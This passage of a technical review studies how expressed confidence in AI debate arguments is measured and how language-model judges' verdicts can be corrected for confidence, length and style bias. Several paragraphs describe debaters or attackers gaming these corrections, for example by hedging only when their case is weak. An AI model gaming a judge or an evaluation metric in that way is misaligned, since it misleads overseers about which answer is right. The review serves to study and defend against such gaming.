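| "The aircraft was carrying a hundred passengers." | 5.0 | "The aircraft was on a test flight." | 5.0 |
| "That rules out a test flight beyond any doubt." | 5.8 | "The crew had probably been checking the engines." | 3.6 |
| "Nobody can say what the airline planned to do next." | 1.0 | "The airline had probably sold no tickets." | 3.6 |

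Which debater sounds surer depends on the rule.

| Rule | Commercial flight | Test flight | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3.93 | 4.07 | Test flight |
| Maximum | 5.8 | 5.0 | Commercial flight |
| Share above 4 | 67% | 33% | Commercial flight |
| Share above 3.5 | 67% | 100% | Test flight |

Adjusting for the mean would shift the verdict towards the true answer, and adjusting for the maximum would shift it towards the false one. Moving the threshold by half a point has the same effect as changing the rule.

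Each rule has its own bias. The mean weights every sentence equally, so an admission of uncertainty about a side issue, such as the airline's later plans, offsets a firm statement about the main claim. The maximum uses only the most emphatic sentence, so it partly measures length, because longer arguments have more chances to contain a very emphatic one. The share of sentences above a threshold counts a sentence that barely passes the same as one at the top of the scale.

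Pei and Jurgens collected ratings only for single sentences, so their data cannot show which rule is best. An analyst could have people rate a sample of whole arguments and keep the rule that matches those ratings most closely. The sample would ideally include arguments on which the rules disagree, because arguments on which they agree don't help in choosing between them.

### From science and news to debates

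A classifier usually does worse on texts unlike its training data, a problem called domain shift. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) encountered this problem in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, when they tried to measure hedging in the controversy over genetically modified crops. They rebuilt the method that had won the Wikipedia part of the 2010 competition, trained it on the competition's data, and tested it on 153 sentences from scientific abstracts and US newspapers that two annotators had labeled the same way.

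| Training data | F1 on its own kind of text | F1 on the crop texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 87.8 | 60 |
| Wikipedia | 69.6 | 45 |
| Both | 72.0 | 34 |

About 24% of the 153 sentences were uncertain, so flagging every sentence would have given an F1 score of 39. The model trained on both corpora scored lower. It found 93% of the uncertain sentences, but only 21% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain, probably because it had learned too many cues. Adding training data from the wrong kind of text can therefore make a classifier worse, as it did for the fine-tuned SciBERT model on Reddit arguments.

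The biology model scored 65 on the abstracts and 57 on the newspaper articles. Choi and colleagues then adjusted its settings on the 153 sentences themselves, which should have favored it, and its score rose to 79 on the abstracts but fell to 56 on the newspaper articles. The model also tended to flag long sentences as uncertain, since they are more likely to contain a cue. The sentences it wrongly flagged averaged 35 words, and the uncertain ones it missed averaged 22. In a debate, this error would make the confidence score depend on length, which is often a covariate in the same regression.

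The sample was small and the method is old. The 11B Llama model's errors on unseen sources in 2025 were all between 0.82 and 0.92, so larger models seem to handle a change of genre better. But even Reddit arguments differ from debates between models. Debaters quote and paraphrase each other and speak to the judge about their opponent's honesty. Scientific findings contain hardly any of the bold type and capitals that Kenton and colleagues saw when they trained critics against a judge.

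Debaters trained on adjusted verdicts could also exploit a classifier's mistakes, just as they could exploit a word list's. A tagger trained on the Wikipedia labels would be easy to exploit because it classifies "clearly" as a sign of uncertainty. Adding the word could persuade the judge and also lower the debater's confidence score, so the adjustment would increase the debater's advantage.

An analyst using a trained classifier on debates therefore needs gold labels from debates, which are careful human ratings treated as the reference. It makes sense to check hedged arguments separately, since the correlation of 0.593 in Ghafouri and colleagues' survey did not reveal a failure on them. If the debaters are still training, the analyst should also collect new ratings periodically, because a classifier that matched human readers on early debates may not match them on later ones.

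## Language models as raters of confidence

A general-purpose language model can rate expressed confidence without the hundreds of rated texts needed to train a classifier. The analyst describes expressed confidence in a prompt, adds the argument and asks for a number. Rating confidence and judging the debate are separate tasks, even if one model does both, and the rating prompt should not include the verdict.

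### Writing the prompt

A prompt for the aircraft debate might read like this invented example.

> Rate how confident the argument below sounds, from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (complete certainty). Go only by its tone and wording. Ignore whether it is true, well reasoned or likely to win. Readers usually put "probably" at about 70 and "almost certain" at about 95. Reply with only a number.

The prompt includes the instruction to ignore truth because the model may well have learned in training what kind of flight crashed in 2000, and might otherwise give the emphatic argument a lower rating for being false. The two reference phrases are anchors that tie the model's ratings to human ones. Their values are median ratings from Fagen-Ulmschneider's *Perception of Probability Words* (2023). The reply is limited to a bare number so that a program can read it easily.

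### Two published raters

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite language models' answers so that the confidence they express matches how often they are right, and use a language model to rate that confidence. They prompt it to give a rating from 0 to 100 based on tone and linguistic cues, without outside knowledge. The prompt also includes phrases that people rated in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, with the mean and standard deviation of each phrase's ratings. The standard deviation shows the model how much readers disagree about a phrase.

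Yeh and colleagues have three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each rate a text three times. They rescale the nine scores to run from 0 to 1 and fit a Beta distribution, a curve over that range with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and its concentration, α + β, is higher when the ratings agree more closely. Nine ratings with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give α = 12 and β = 3, a concentration of 15. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2, the concentration is 3. In a verdict regression, the mean would be the confidence score, and arguments with a low concentration would need a human rating.

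*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses a single rater, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, to score the "decisiveness" of each sentence from 0 to 1. The prompt comes from *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), and the approach goes back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). This line of work compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again. Decisiveness is meant to match what a human reader perceives, so it is close to expressed confidence.

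Both papers compare their raters with people.

| Rater | Texts | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues' three models | Statements with common hedging phrases | Spearman correlation of 0.85 |
| Liu and Cohan's Gemini-2.0-Flash | 16 phrases, in 110 sentences each | Average score within 0.08 of the human median for every phrase |
| Liu and Cohan's Gemini-2.0-Flash | The 800 texts rated for Ghafouri and colleagues | Spearman correlation of 0.66 |

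The correlation of 0.85 probably overstates the rater's accuracy, because the rated phrases in the prompt come from the same source as the test. The 16-phrase test averages over 110 sentences per phrase, which hides errors on individual sentences. Agreement is lowest on the 800 texts, which are the closest to debate arguments. The Pearson correlation there is 0.68, so the rater's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the human ratings. The rater still does slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o model of Ghafouri and colleagues, with a squared error of 0.64 against about 0.72 in Liu and Cohan's comparison.

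Liu and Cohan chose Gemini-2.0-Flash after testing eight models on those same 800 texts, each at its best temperature setting, so the winner's lead may be partly luck. Newer models were not better raters. GPT-5 had a Pearson correlation of 0.55, against 0.64 for GPT-4o, and Gemini-3-Flash had a Spearman correlation of only 0.48. An analyst should test several raters on gold labels from debates instead of assuming the strongest model rates best.

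### Single scores and comparisons

Language models tend to reuse the same few numbers when they score texts, which researchers call heaping. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models rate political texts from 1 to 9 and found that Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Heaping is more likely on finer scales such as 0 to 100, where models tend to give multiples of 5 and 10. If two arguments both score 80, a verdict regression can't adjust for a difference in confidence between them, even if one sounds clearly surer.

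One remedy uses the probabilities that the model gives to each possible score, not just its top choice. The analyst takes their weighted average.

score = Σ (probability of k × k) ÷ Σ (probability of k), for k from 1 to 9

Suppose the model gives 8 a probability of 0.60, 7 a probability of 0.30 and 9 a probability of 0.05, with the rest on words that are not scores. The weighted score is 7.35 ÷ 0.95, or 7.7, whereas simply asking for a score would return 8. Weighting helps less with models that put nearly all their probability on one number, as Llama-3.3-70B does.

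The method also needs the token probabilities, which commercial services restrict. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the twenty most likely tokens that OpenAI returned usually left out at least one of the nine scores for more than 90% of texts. The missing scores are unlikely, so leaving them out should rarely change the average much. The scale stops at 9 because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens. A 0-to-100 prompt like Yeh and colleagues' would therefore need a more complicated calculation.

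The alternative is to show the rater two texts and ask which has more of the quality. Licht and colleagues ask in both orders, to cancel any preference for the text in one position, and then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text *i* a strength *z* so that

P(rater picks i over j) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

If a rater picks the emphatic aircraft argument over the hedged one 90% of the time, the two arguments' strengths in the model differ by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

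Licht and colleagues tested both methods on three qualities: fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. They did not test confidence, but grandstanding is also a matter of rhetorical style. The reference scores come from thousands of comparisons by people. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B with five worked examples in the prompt, using probability weighting for the single scores. The error is the typical distance from the reference score, so lower is better.

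| Quality | Rank correlation, single scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Error, single scores | Error, comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Scoring texts one at a time ordered them more accurately than comparing them did on all three qualities, whereas people usually rate more reliably by comparison. But comparisons gave smaller errors on two of the three qualities, which matters because a verdict regression uses the size of the gap between two arguments as well as their order. The regression estimates its own weight for the score, so it can correct a stretched scale, but it cannot correct heaping, where many scores fall on the same few values.

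For some models, the worked examples mattered more than the choice of method. With single scores, Qwen-2.5-7B's rank correlation on fear of immigration was 0.63 without the examples and 0.81 with them. Choosing examples to illustrate particular points on the scale was not reliably better than picking five at random.

Asking a rater which of two opposing arguments sounds surer is close to asking it to judge the debate, and the better answer may influence the rater as it does the judge. Comparing each argument with arguments from unrelated debates avoids this problem. It also puts all the arguments on one scale, which comparisons within separate debates cannot do.

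Comparing arguments in pairs takes more requests than scoring them one at a time. A thousand debates contain 2,000 arguments, which need 2,000 requests for single scores. Comparing every possible pair once would take almost two million. With about 20 comparisons per argument, roughly the number in the advertisement and grandstanding data, the total is 20,000 pairs, or 40,000 requests if each pair is shown in both orders.

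### Averaging repeated ratings

Yeh and colleagues average repeated ratings, a method Licht and colleagues did not test. When a model samples its replies, each rating is drawn from the same probabilities that the weighted score uses directly, so the average approximates that score. Averaging also works with models whose probabilities are hidden.

Repeating a rating with the same model soon adds little. Suppose that different models' ratings of an argument have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one model's repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 6. The average of three ratings from each of three models then has a standard deviation of √(100 ÷ 3 + 36 ÷ 9), or 6.1 points. Taking ten ratings from each model lowers this to 5.9, while using six models instead of three, still with three ratings each, lowers it to 4.3. Neither change reduces an error that every model makes in the same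 direction.

An analyst with enough human comparisons can fine-tune a much smaller model instead of prompting a large one. Licht and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large on 500 human comparisons of grandstanding, and it reached a rank correlation of 0.67, about the same as the best prompted model (0.66). With all 32,308 training comparisons, it reached 0.78. The training and test texts came from the same hearings, so these results may not hold for other kinds of text.

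### Asking for a list of markers

The analyst can ask the model to list the epistemic markers in an argument and compute the score from the list, instead of asking the model for a number. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained models to infer the best explanation from incomplete evidence and used language models to score the written reasoning. One score measures the density of probabilistic language and hedging. Another uses a list to measure how much of the evidence the reasoning covers. The rater lists the details in the question and marks each one as addressed or not, and the score is the share addressed.

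For a debate, the rater could list each marker, label it a hedge or a booster, and record whose doubt it expresses and which claim it applies to. This would avoid most of the errors that word lists make. The model can recognize "May" as a month, attribute a quoted "probably" to the opponent, and see that "perhaps in the afternoon" concerns only the time. A program can then catch any markers the model made up by checking that each one occurs in the argument.

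Liu and Cohan give some evidence that models can do this. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite extract the markers from language models' answers and checked 300 samples by hand. Of the markers it extracted, 97% were correct, and it missed none. But the answers were short, and Liu and Cohan had told the models that wrote them to use at most one marker per sentence and discarded sentences with more. Debates will be harder, since the hedged aircraft argument has both "I think" and "may" in one sentence.

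A list of markers still misses flat assertions, which contain none. Liu and Cohan treat the absence of a marker as its own category, and an analyst could do the same by adding the share of unmarked sentences to the regression.

Marker counts are also easy to manipulate. Salimi and colleagues left hedging out of their training reward and chose measures that a model could not easily raise by writing or hedging more. The density of uncertainty wording still rose from 0.87 to 1.37, so training a model on other measures can change how much it hedges.

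### When the rater's errors depend on the answer

Unlike a word list, a language model contains facts about aviation, which can bias its confidence ratings. If its training data included the fact that the crashed aircraft was on a commercial flight, it might score the true argument too high, because that argument seems better grounded, and the false one too low. This narrows the gap between their scores and weakens the correction. The error is differential because its direction depends on which side is right. Sound reasoning can have a similar effect. If the model rates an argument as more confident because it is well supported, the regression attributes to tone some of the votes that the support earned.

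Telling a model to ignore truth may reduce the effect of truth on its confidence ratings, but agreement with human ratings doesn't show that the instruction works. When Yeh and colleagues measured the confidence of individual phrases, they avoided the problem by putting each phrase into statements that a rater cannot check, such as "The neighbour is home." Debaters make claims that a model can check, so an analyst needs a different test. One option is to write a true and a false version of each sentence, such as "The aircraft was probably on a commercial flight" and "The aircraft was probably on a test flight", and have the model rate both. The average difference between the two ratings over many pairs measures how much truth affects them.

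A rater can also share the judge's biases, especially when both come from the same model family. For example, if the judge favors numbered points and the rater mistakes them for confidence, arguments that use them get inflated confidence scores and also win more often. The regression then attributes to confidence votes that were due to formatting. This error is differential unless formatting is also a covariate. A bias in the rater that doesn't affect the judge only adds noise.

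Researchers already reuse language models in ways that risk circularity. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their work, because language models judged the reasoning both during training and in the final evaluation. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, all three raters were also among the five models whose answers they rated. The same raters helped choose the new wording and then measured whether it had worked.

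Using a rater from a different developer than the judge's is a sensible precaution, but the two models may still make the same errors. Models from the same family may not share errors, since Licht and colleagues found that they often agreed only moderately. The direct check for shared errors is to subtract the gold labels from the rater's scores and see whether the difference predicts the judge's verdicts.

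The wording of the prompt causes a different kind of error. Under Yeh and colleagues' prompt, a firm statement that there isn't enough information scores near 100, and a guess or an abstention scores near 0. The first rule has the same effect as the instructions that Ghafouri and colleagues gave their coders. If an honest debater firmly says that the records do not settle what kind of flight it was, and the opponent is emphatic, both score near 100 and the regression has no difference in confidence to correct for. A prompt that measured commitment to an answer would score the honest debater near 0 and produce a large correction.

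The same prompt gives sentences without hedges scores near 100, including bare short answers. This fixes the main weakness of word lists. But a flat assertion already scores close to the maximum, so adding "undoubtedly" hardly changes the score. If the judge rewards "undoubtedly", the score won't capture most of that effect.

Denials are a problem for Liu and Cohan's scale. Their rater gives sentences with "almost no chance" an average score of 0.03, close to the 0.02 that people assign to the phrase as a probability. But a debater who writes "There is almost no chance that this was a test flight" sounds very sure of the denial. To measure the debater's confidence in their own position, the analyst would have to subtract the score from 1, giving 0.97. This matters because debaters spend much of their time denying their opponents' claims.

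These conventions cause ordinary measurement error if firm refusals, bare answers and denials are equally common among right and wrong debaters, and among winners and losers. If honest debaters say more often that the evidence is missing, the error is differential because it depends on which side is right. The analyst can have the rater flag such statements separately and include the flag as a covariate.

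### Choosing a measure

| | Word list | Trained classifier | Prompted language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Almost none after choosing the words | Hundreds or thousands of human ratings, then cheap to run | No training data, but one or more model requests per argument |
| Transparency | Anyone can recount the words | Gives repeatable scores that are hard to trace to particular words | Hard to trace unless it lists markers; a commercial provider may change the model |
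| Sensitivity to context | Little beyond a rule for negation | Good on texts like its training data | Can take in the whole argument |
| Likely errors | Misses flat assertions; counts quoted and ambiguous words | Fails on unfamiliar kinds of text; may react to length | Reacts to truth or quality; shares the judge's habits; depends on the prompt's conventions |

All three need gold labels from debates to measure their errors. The prompted rater is the easiest to start with but the most likely to produce differential error, because it is the only one that can recognize a true answer, and it often resembles the judge.

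An analyst using a prompted rater can add word-list scores with almost no extra work. The arguments whose two scores differ most are good candidates for human rating.

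## Putting a confidence score into a regression of verdicts

An analyst can adjust verdicts for a confidence score only after estimating how strongly the judge responds to it. The regression that estimates this extends the Bradley–Terry model, which Licht and colleagues used to turn pairwise comparisons into a scale. For debates, the model gives each debater a strength β, and the log-odds that debater A beats debater B equal A's strength minus B's. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 is an even chance, 1.6 is about 83% and −1.6 is about 17%.

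The verdict regression adds a term for each covariate:

log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is A's value of a covariate, such as length or confidence score, minus B's. Each γ is the estimated weight that difference carries in the judge's verdicts.

Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, traces such terms to home advantage in sport. If two teams are equally strong, the home team wins with probability exp(γ) ÷ (1 + exp(γ)). Speaking first in a debate can have a similar effect, so the analyst adds a covariate that is +1 if A speaks first and −1 if B does. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates with GPT-4o as judge were sensitive to speaker order and to the strength of the debating models, which is a reason to include both in the regression.

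Yan requires every covariate to change sign when A and B swap places, because whatever helps one side hurts the other equally. A difference between two scores changes sign automatically.

### Length control and style control

Researchers first used this kind of regression on language-model judges to deal with length. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo acts as judge and compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The judge favored long answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction. They divided the length difference by its standard deviation and applied the tanh function, which flattens large values, so extra words add little beyond a certain gap.

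They then set the length term to zero and computed the win rate from the remaining terms, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A model compared with itself still wins 50% of the time, because its length difference is already zero. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, a small gain (p = 0.07).

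Chatbot Arena adopted the idea for its leaderboard. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), first published as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added response length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the site's Bradley–Terry model. Length had the largest weight. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

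Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, applied the same control to verdicts by GPT-4 Turbo and tried to game it. Without style control, instructing Llama-3.1-70B to answer with as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. Another version, told to use as much markdown (headers, bold and lists) as possible, scored 44.9 without control and 34.9 with it. This looks like overcorrection, since the extra markdown had barely raised the score and the control still deducted points for it. A control for confidence could overcorrect in the same way against a debater whose boosters fail to impress the judge.

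A recent use of style control shows how much a weight depends on the other covariates. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French-language votes that people cast on 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government runs. The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in bold text raises the odds of winning.

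| Covariates in the regression, besides the models' strengths | Increase in the odds from bold text |
| --- | --- |
| Bold text only | 27.0% |
| Bold text and four other formatting features | 19.0% |
| Formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure | 11.0% |

The estimate shrinks because longer answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists, and the estimate for a feature tested alone includes the effects of features correlated with it. A confidence score entered alone would have the same problem if, for example, debaters who sound sure also write longer arguments. The confidence regression therefore needs to include at least length and formatting as well.

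### From a leaderboard to a single verdict

The purpose of a debate is to reach a verdict on one question, not to estimate each model's strength for a leaderboard. Many debate experiments use two copies of the same model, so their strengths cancel in the regression. Setting every difference to zero then leaves log-odds of zero, and the regression predicts an even chance in every debate.

The analyst therefore has to start from the judge's log-odds for the individual debate and subtract only the confidence term. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a similar adjustment to bring language-model judges closer to human ratings. They convert the judge's probabilities to a score on the log-odds scale, subtract a weighted sum of covariates and rescale the result.

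Suppose a judge reads the aircraft debate ten times and picks the test flight eight times. Its log-odds for the test flight are ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39. Suppose also that the confidence gap of 0.6 between the arguments is one standard deviation, and that the regression weight is 1.6 per standard deviation. The adjusted log-odds are 1.39 − 1.6 = −0.21, which is a 45% chance for the test flight, so the adjusted verdict narrowly favors the commercial flight.

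A single vote is not enough for this calculation. A unanimous vote gives infinite log-odds, so Maia Polo and colleagues add a small constant, such as 0.01, to each probability and rescale. A unanimous vote then has log-odds of 4.6, and a correction of 1.6 would not overturn the verdict. They also draw repeated verdicts when a judge reasons before answering, because the probability it gives its final answer depends on the reasoning it has just written.

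### Coding the confidence difference

In *Style over Substance?* (2026), adding hedges to confident versions of papers lowered the scores from all three language-model reviewers, but adding boosters did not reliably raise them. This casts doubt on the assumption behind a single confidence score, that more certainty always helps, and by the same amount at every point on the scale. With separate terms for hedges and boosters, the booster weight can be zero or negative.

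Chatbot Arena's *Sentiment Control* addressed a similar problem with tone. A language model sorted answers into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive", and the regression used the categories instead of a single scale. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A straight line from negative to positive would have missed this pattern. An analyst can likewise split a graded confidence score into bands, such as hesitant, neutral and emphatic.

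Separate terms for hedges and boosters also limit the damage from a bad word list. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) counted hedges, boosters and maximizers (words such as "completely") per 100 words. The hedge count showed a clear pattern, with people hedging about 40% more often than the models. The booster count was less consistent, perhaps because its list included "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses. Subtracting one count from the other would have made the hedge result less clear too.

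The differences also need a common unit, or the analyst cannot compare the weights. Li and colleagues at Chatbot Arena divide the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. This method fails for a word-list score that can be negative. The aircraft arguments scored −4.2 and 8.0, so their relative difference would be 12.2 ÷ 3.8, or 3.2, on a measure meant to stay between −1 and 1. If the hedged argument had scored −8.0, the sum would be zero and the division impossible.

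Zilinskas and colleagues instead divide the raw difference by its standard deviation, which works for any score. In their larger models they also cap each difference at its 1st and 99th percentiles, so a few extreme answers do not determine the weight.

Confidence may also matter more in a short argument, where one "undoubtedly" is a larger part of the text. The regression can account for this with an interaction term that multiplies the difference in confidence by the average length of the two arguments. The average is the same in either order, so the term changes sign when A and B are swapped, as the rule about swapping sides requires. Multiplying by the difference in length would break that rule, because both differences change sign and their product stays the same. If one argument were both more confident and longer, the product would be positive in either order and would help whichever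 argument the analyst called A.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested ten interactions between formatting features, each as a product of two differences between the answers, and found none reliable. This is weak evidence that the features don't interact, because when the order of answers is balanced, such products should have weights near zero even if the features reinforce each other. Their comparison of short and long conversations is sounder because both answers have the same number of turns. Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one turn and by 7.4% after several. The extra turns may not have caused this drop, since people chose whether to continue. Still, an analyst of debates with different numbers of rounds should let the confidence weight vary with the number of rounds.

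Debater terms separate the effect of a debater's general ability from the effect of its tone. Zilinskas and colleagues' full regression put the effect of bold text at 11.0%. Without terms for the models' strengths, the estimate was 29.1%, because the more popular models also used more bold text. Yan shows that if every competitor has a fixed value of a covariate, the regression cannot distinguish the covariate's effect from the competitors' strengths. The analyst can therefore estimate a confidence weight only if at least some debaters sound surer in some debates than in others.

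Both debaters answer the same question, so its topic cannot favor either of them, but one answer may be easier to defend. An analyst with several debates on each question can add a term per question for which answer debater A defends. The confidence weight is then estimated only by comparing debates on the same question. Without these terms, the analyst should at least compute uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because debates on the same question are not independent.

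### Two regressions on the same debates

A large confidence weight does not prove bias, because confidence may be a sign of being right. To measure the bias, the analyst fits a second regression with the same covariates, using debates on questions with known answers. This truth regression predicts which side is right instead of which side the judge picks. Confidence bias is the confidence weight in the verdict regression minus the confidence weight in the truth regression.

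Suppose confidence has a weight of 1.6 per standard deviation in predicting the judge's verdicts and 0.4 in predicting the correct ones. When two arguments are otherwise evenly matched and one sounds a standard deviation more confident, the judge picks the more confident one 83% of the time, but that argument is right only 60% of the time. The excess weight is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. A negative excess would mean that the judge gives confidence too little weight.

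Maia Polo and colleagues' model is the closest published work to this definition. It also describes a judge's departures from a standard as weights on covariates, but its standard is human ratings. Confidence may sway people too, and a judge swayed in the same way would show no gap from those ratings due to confidence.

Fitting a single regression of verdicts with the right answer as a covariate would overstate the bias. A judge who does not know the answer, and who gives confidence exactly the weight it deserves, will still vote for the more confident side more often than the right answer alone explains, and this sensible behavior would appear as bias in the regression.

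The two-regression method has a weakness when the judge only casts votes. If confidence is the only clue and the surer side is right 60% of the time, the most accurate judge votes for the surer side every time. The verdict regression then gives confidence a very large weight, even though no other policy would get more answers right. This problem goes away if the judge instead gives the probability that each side is right, and the verdict regression uses that probability as its outcome. A judge that gives the surer side 60% then gets a weight of 0.4 and an excess of zero.

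### Whether to remove all of the effect

Setting the confidence difference to zero removes the whole 1.6, including the 0.4 that helps predict the right answer. This choice can determine the verdict, as it does in the aircraft debate.

| Correction | Log-odds for the test flight | Probability | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.39 | 80% | Test flight |
| Remove the excess of 1.2 | 0.19 | 55% | Test flight |
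| Remove all 1.6 | −0.21 | 45% | Commercial flight |

Full control gives the right answer here, but one debate isn't enough to show which correction is better. If the weights are accurate and the judge weighs everything else correctly, the more confident side should be right in about 55% of debates like this one.

The case for removing the whole effect is that confidence is a nuisance variable. Debaters often argue for an assigned side, so their tone need not reflect what they believe. The 0.4 can also disappear, because a debater can add "undoubtedly" to a false claim as easily as to a true one. Dubois and colleagues make this point about length, which may predict quality only until developers start optimizing for the metric. If the analyst removes only the excess, a debater in an even contest could still raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by sounding one standard deviation surer,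 and a debater trained to win would learn to do this.

Others would treat confidence as legitimate evidence. A hedge can change a debater's claim, since "probably on a commercial flight" commits the debater to less than "on a commercial flight". In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the strength of a commitment as content that should affect a verdict. They made small edits to texts and had human annotators decide which version was better. The seven language-model judges they tested detected when a claim became broader but largely missed when it was stated with stronger commitment. This suggests that in some settings the excess could be negative, and full control would then make the judge worse. Irving and colleagues' proposal that debaters state their confidence in each point also depends on a judge who takes that confidence into account.

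The Compar:IA results give some support to this second view, although they concern formatting and length. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that do not rely on votes. The fully adjusted ranking agreed less well than the raw one with six of them, including Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.635. The confidence intervals for all of these changes include zero, so the data do not show whether adjustment helped or harmed. Zilinskas and colleagues cannot tell whether voters are swayed by presentation or whether better models also present their answers better, and they recommend publishing both rankings.

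Debates on questions with known answers allow a better test, because the truth regression estimates how much of the confidence weight is justified. Removing only the unjustified part is better for evaluating debaters that have never trained against the judge. For a training reward, removing the whole weight is safer, because debaters control their own tone and can make it less informative about which side is right. The 0.4 comes from questions that someone could already answer, and it may not hold for the harder questions that debate is meant for.

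### What remains when the measurement is exact

Even fully controlling for a perfectly measured covariate does not remove all of its influence. Dubois and colleagues tested their length control by telling models to answer either as concisely as possible while still giving the necessary information, or in as much detail as possible. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates across the concise, standard and detailed versions of each model.

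| Model | Win rates before control | Win rates after control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

Controlling for answer length shrank the range from 41.4 points to 9.7 for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the range shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, although the average win rate rose. A program can count the length of an answer without error, so measurement error cannot explain the remaining range.

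Some of the remainder may be legitimate, because a concise answer can leave out something useful and the judge should mark it down for that. Some may come from the form of the regression, which assumes that the effect of length follows a tanh curve. Dubois and colleagues also deliberately shrink the length weight with a mild penalty. A confidence covariate would face all of these problems, and errors in the confidence score would leave even more of the bias in place.

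Dubois and colleagues added the penalty because an attacker can exploit the length control. The attacker cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lose and the intact ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, length control raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%, and the penalty brought it down to 12.2%.

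A debater could exploit a confidence control in the same way, by hedging heavily when it had the weaker case and matching its opponent's tone when it had the stronger one. The regression would attribute its losses to hedging, and the adjustment would restore some of the votes it lost.

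## Experiments that change only the markers

In a regression fitted to ordinary debates, hedging can appear to cause losses that a weak case caused. An experiment avoids this problem. The researcher adds or removes markers in an answer, leaves everything else unchanged, and counts how many verdicts change. Several teams have done this with language-model judges, mostly on short factual answers, and their results seem to conflict. One judge began rejecting about a fifth of right answers once they contained a hedge, while another rejected almost none.

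### One answer and an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called EMBER. Its first part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to trivia questions, which people had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote every answer twice, once with a hedge and once with a booster. The markers were the twenty most frequent of each kind in language models' output, and common ones such as "I am confident" appear more often than rare ones. The researchers checked the rewrites and edited about 2% by hand.

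Lee and colleagues tested five judges, the newest of which was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and replied yes or no. Because it had the reference answer, it could decide without relying on tone. The table shows how many of GPT-4's answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, with booster | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
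| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
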